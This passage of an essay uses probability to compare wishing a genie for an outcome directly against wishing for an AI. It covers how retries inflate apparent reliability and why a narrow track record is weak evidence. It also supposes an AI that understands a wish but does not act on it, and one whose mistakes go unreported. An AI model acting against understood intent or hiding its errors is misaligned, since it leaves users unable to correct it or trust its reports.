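Everyday use can make an AI system seem more reliable than it would be with a single wish, partly because users can try again. Suppose an agent does what its user meant 80% of the time, and each follow-up message fixes 80% of the remaining failures. After two follow-ups, the agent will have done what the user meant for 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2% of requests. Users may therefore remember it as almost perfect, even though a single wish with no follow-up would have only an 80% chance of being carried out as meant.

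If an agent handles 3,000 requests correctly on the first attempt, a statistician can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%, but only for requests of the same kind made under the same conditions. A wish to remake the world differs from nearly all of those requests, and a genie has far more ways to satisfy the wording of a wish than an agent with a browser would. Even a long and perfect record on tasks such as ordering coffee is therefore weak evidence that a genie would grant the wish as intended.

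Language models regularly take short English phrases in their ordinary sense, which is evidence against the broader pessimistic view that no machine could. A wisher should therefore take seriously the possibility that a genie could understand a wish that refers to their considered judgement, but they would still need some reason to think it would act on what it understood.

Better understanding alone doesn't favour the AI wish. Suppose it raises the chance of a right specification from 0.5 to 0.8 on both routes. With the earlier figures for the other steps, the direct wish would succeed with probability 0.72 and the AI wish with probability 0.52. The gap grows from 0.12 to 0.20 because the extra steps matter more when the specification is more likely to be right.

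The record of present agents is most relevant to a wish for a limited-task AI, which would also take many orders and let its user correct mistakes. But users can repair only the mistakes they find out about. In the earlier example of 20 orders, each with a 10% chance of a mistake, repairing nine mistakes out of ten gave a 0.74 chance of a good enough specification, slightly above the 0.69 needed to match the direct wish. If the user learns of only four mistakes in five and repairs nine-tenths of those, they repair 72% of all mistakes instead of 90%. The chance of completing all 20 orders without an unrepaired mistake falls to 0.972²⁰, or about 0.57. Multiplied by the 0.9 chance of describing the AI correctly, this gives 0.51, which is below the 0.69 needed. A wisher who chooses this kind of AI should therefore ask for one that reports mistakes without being asked.
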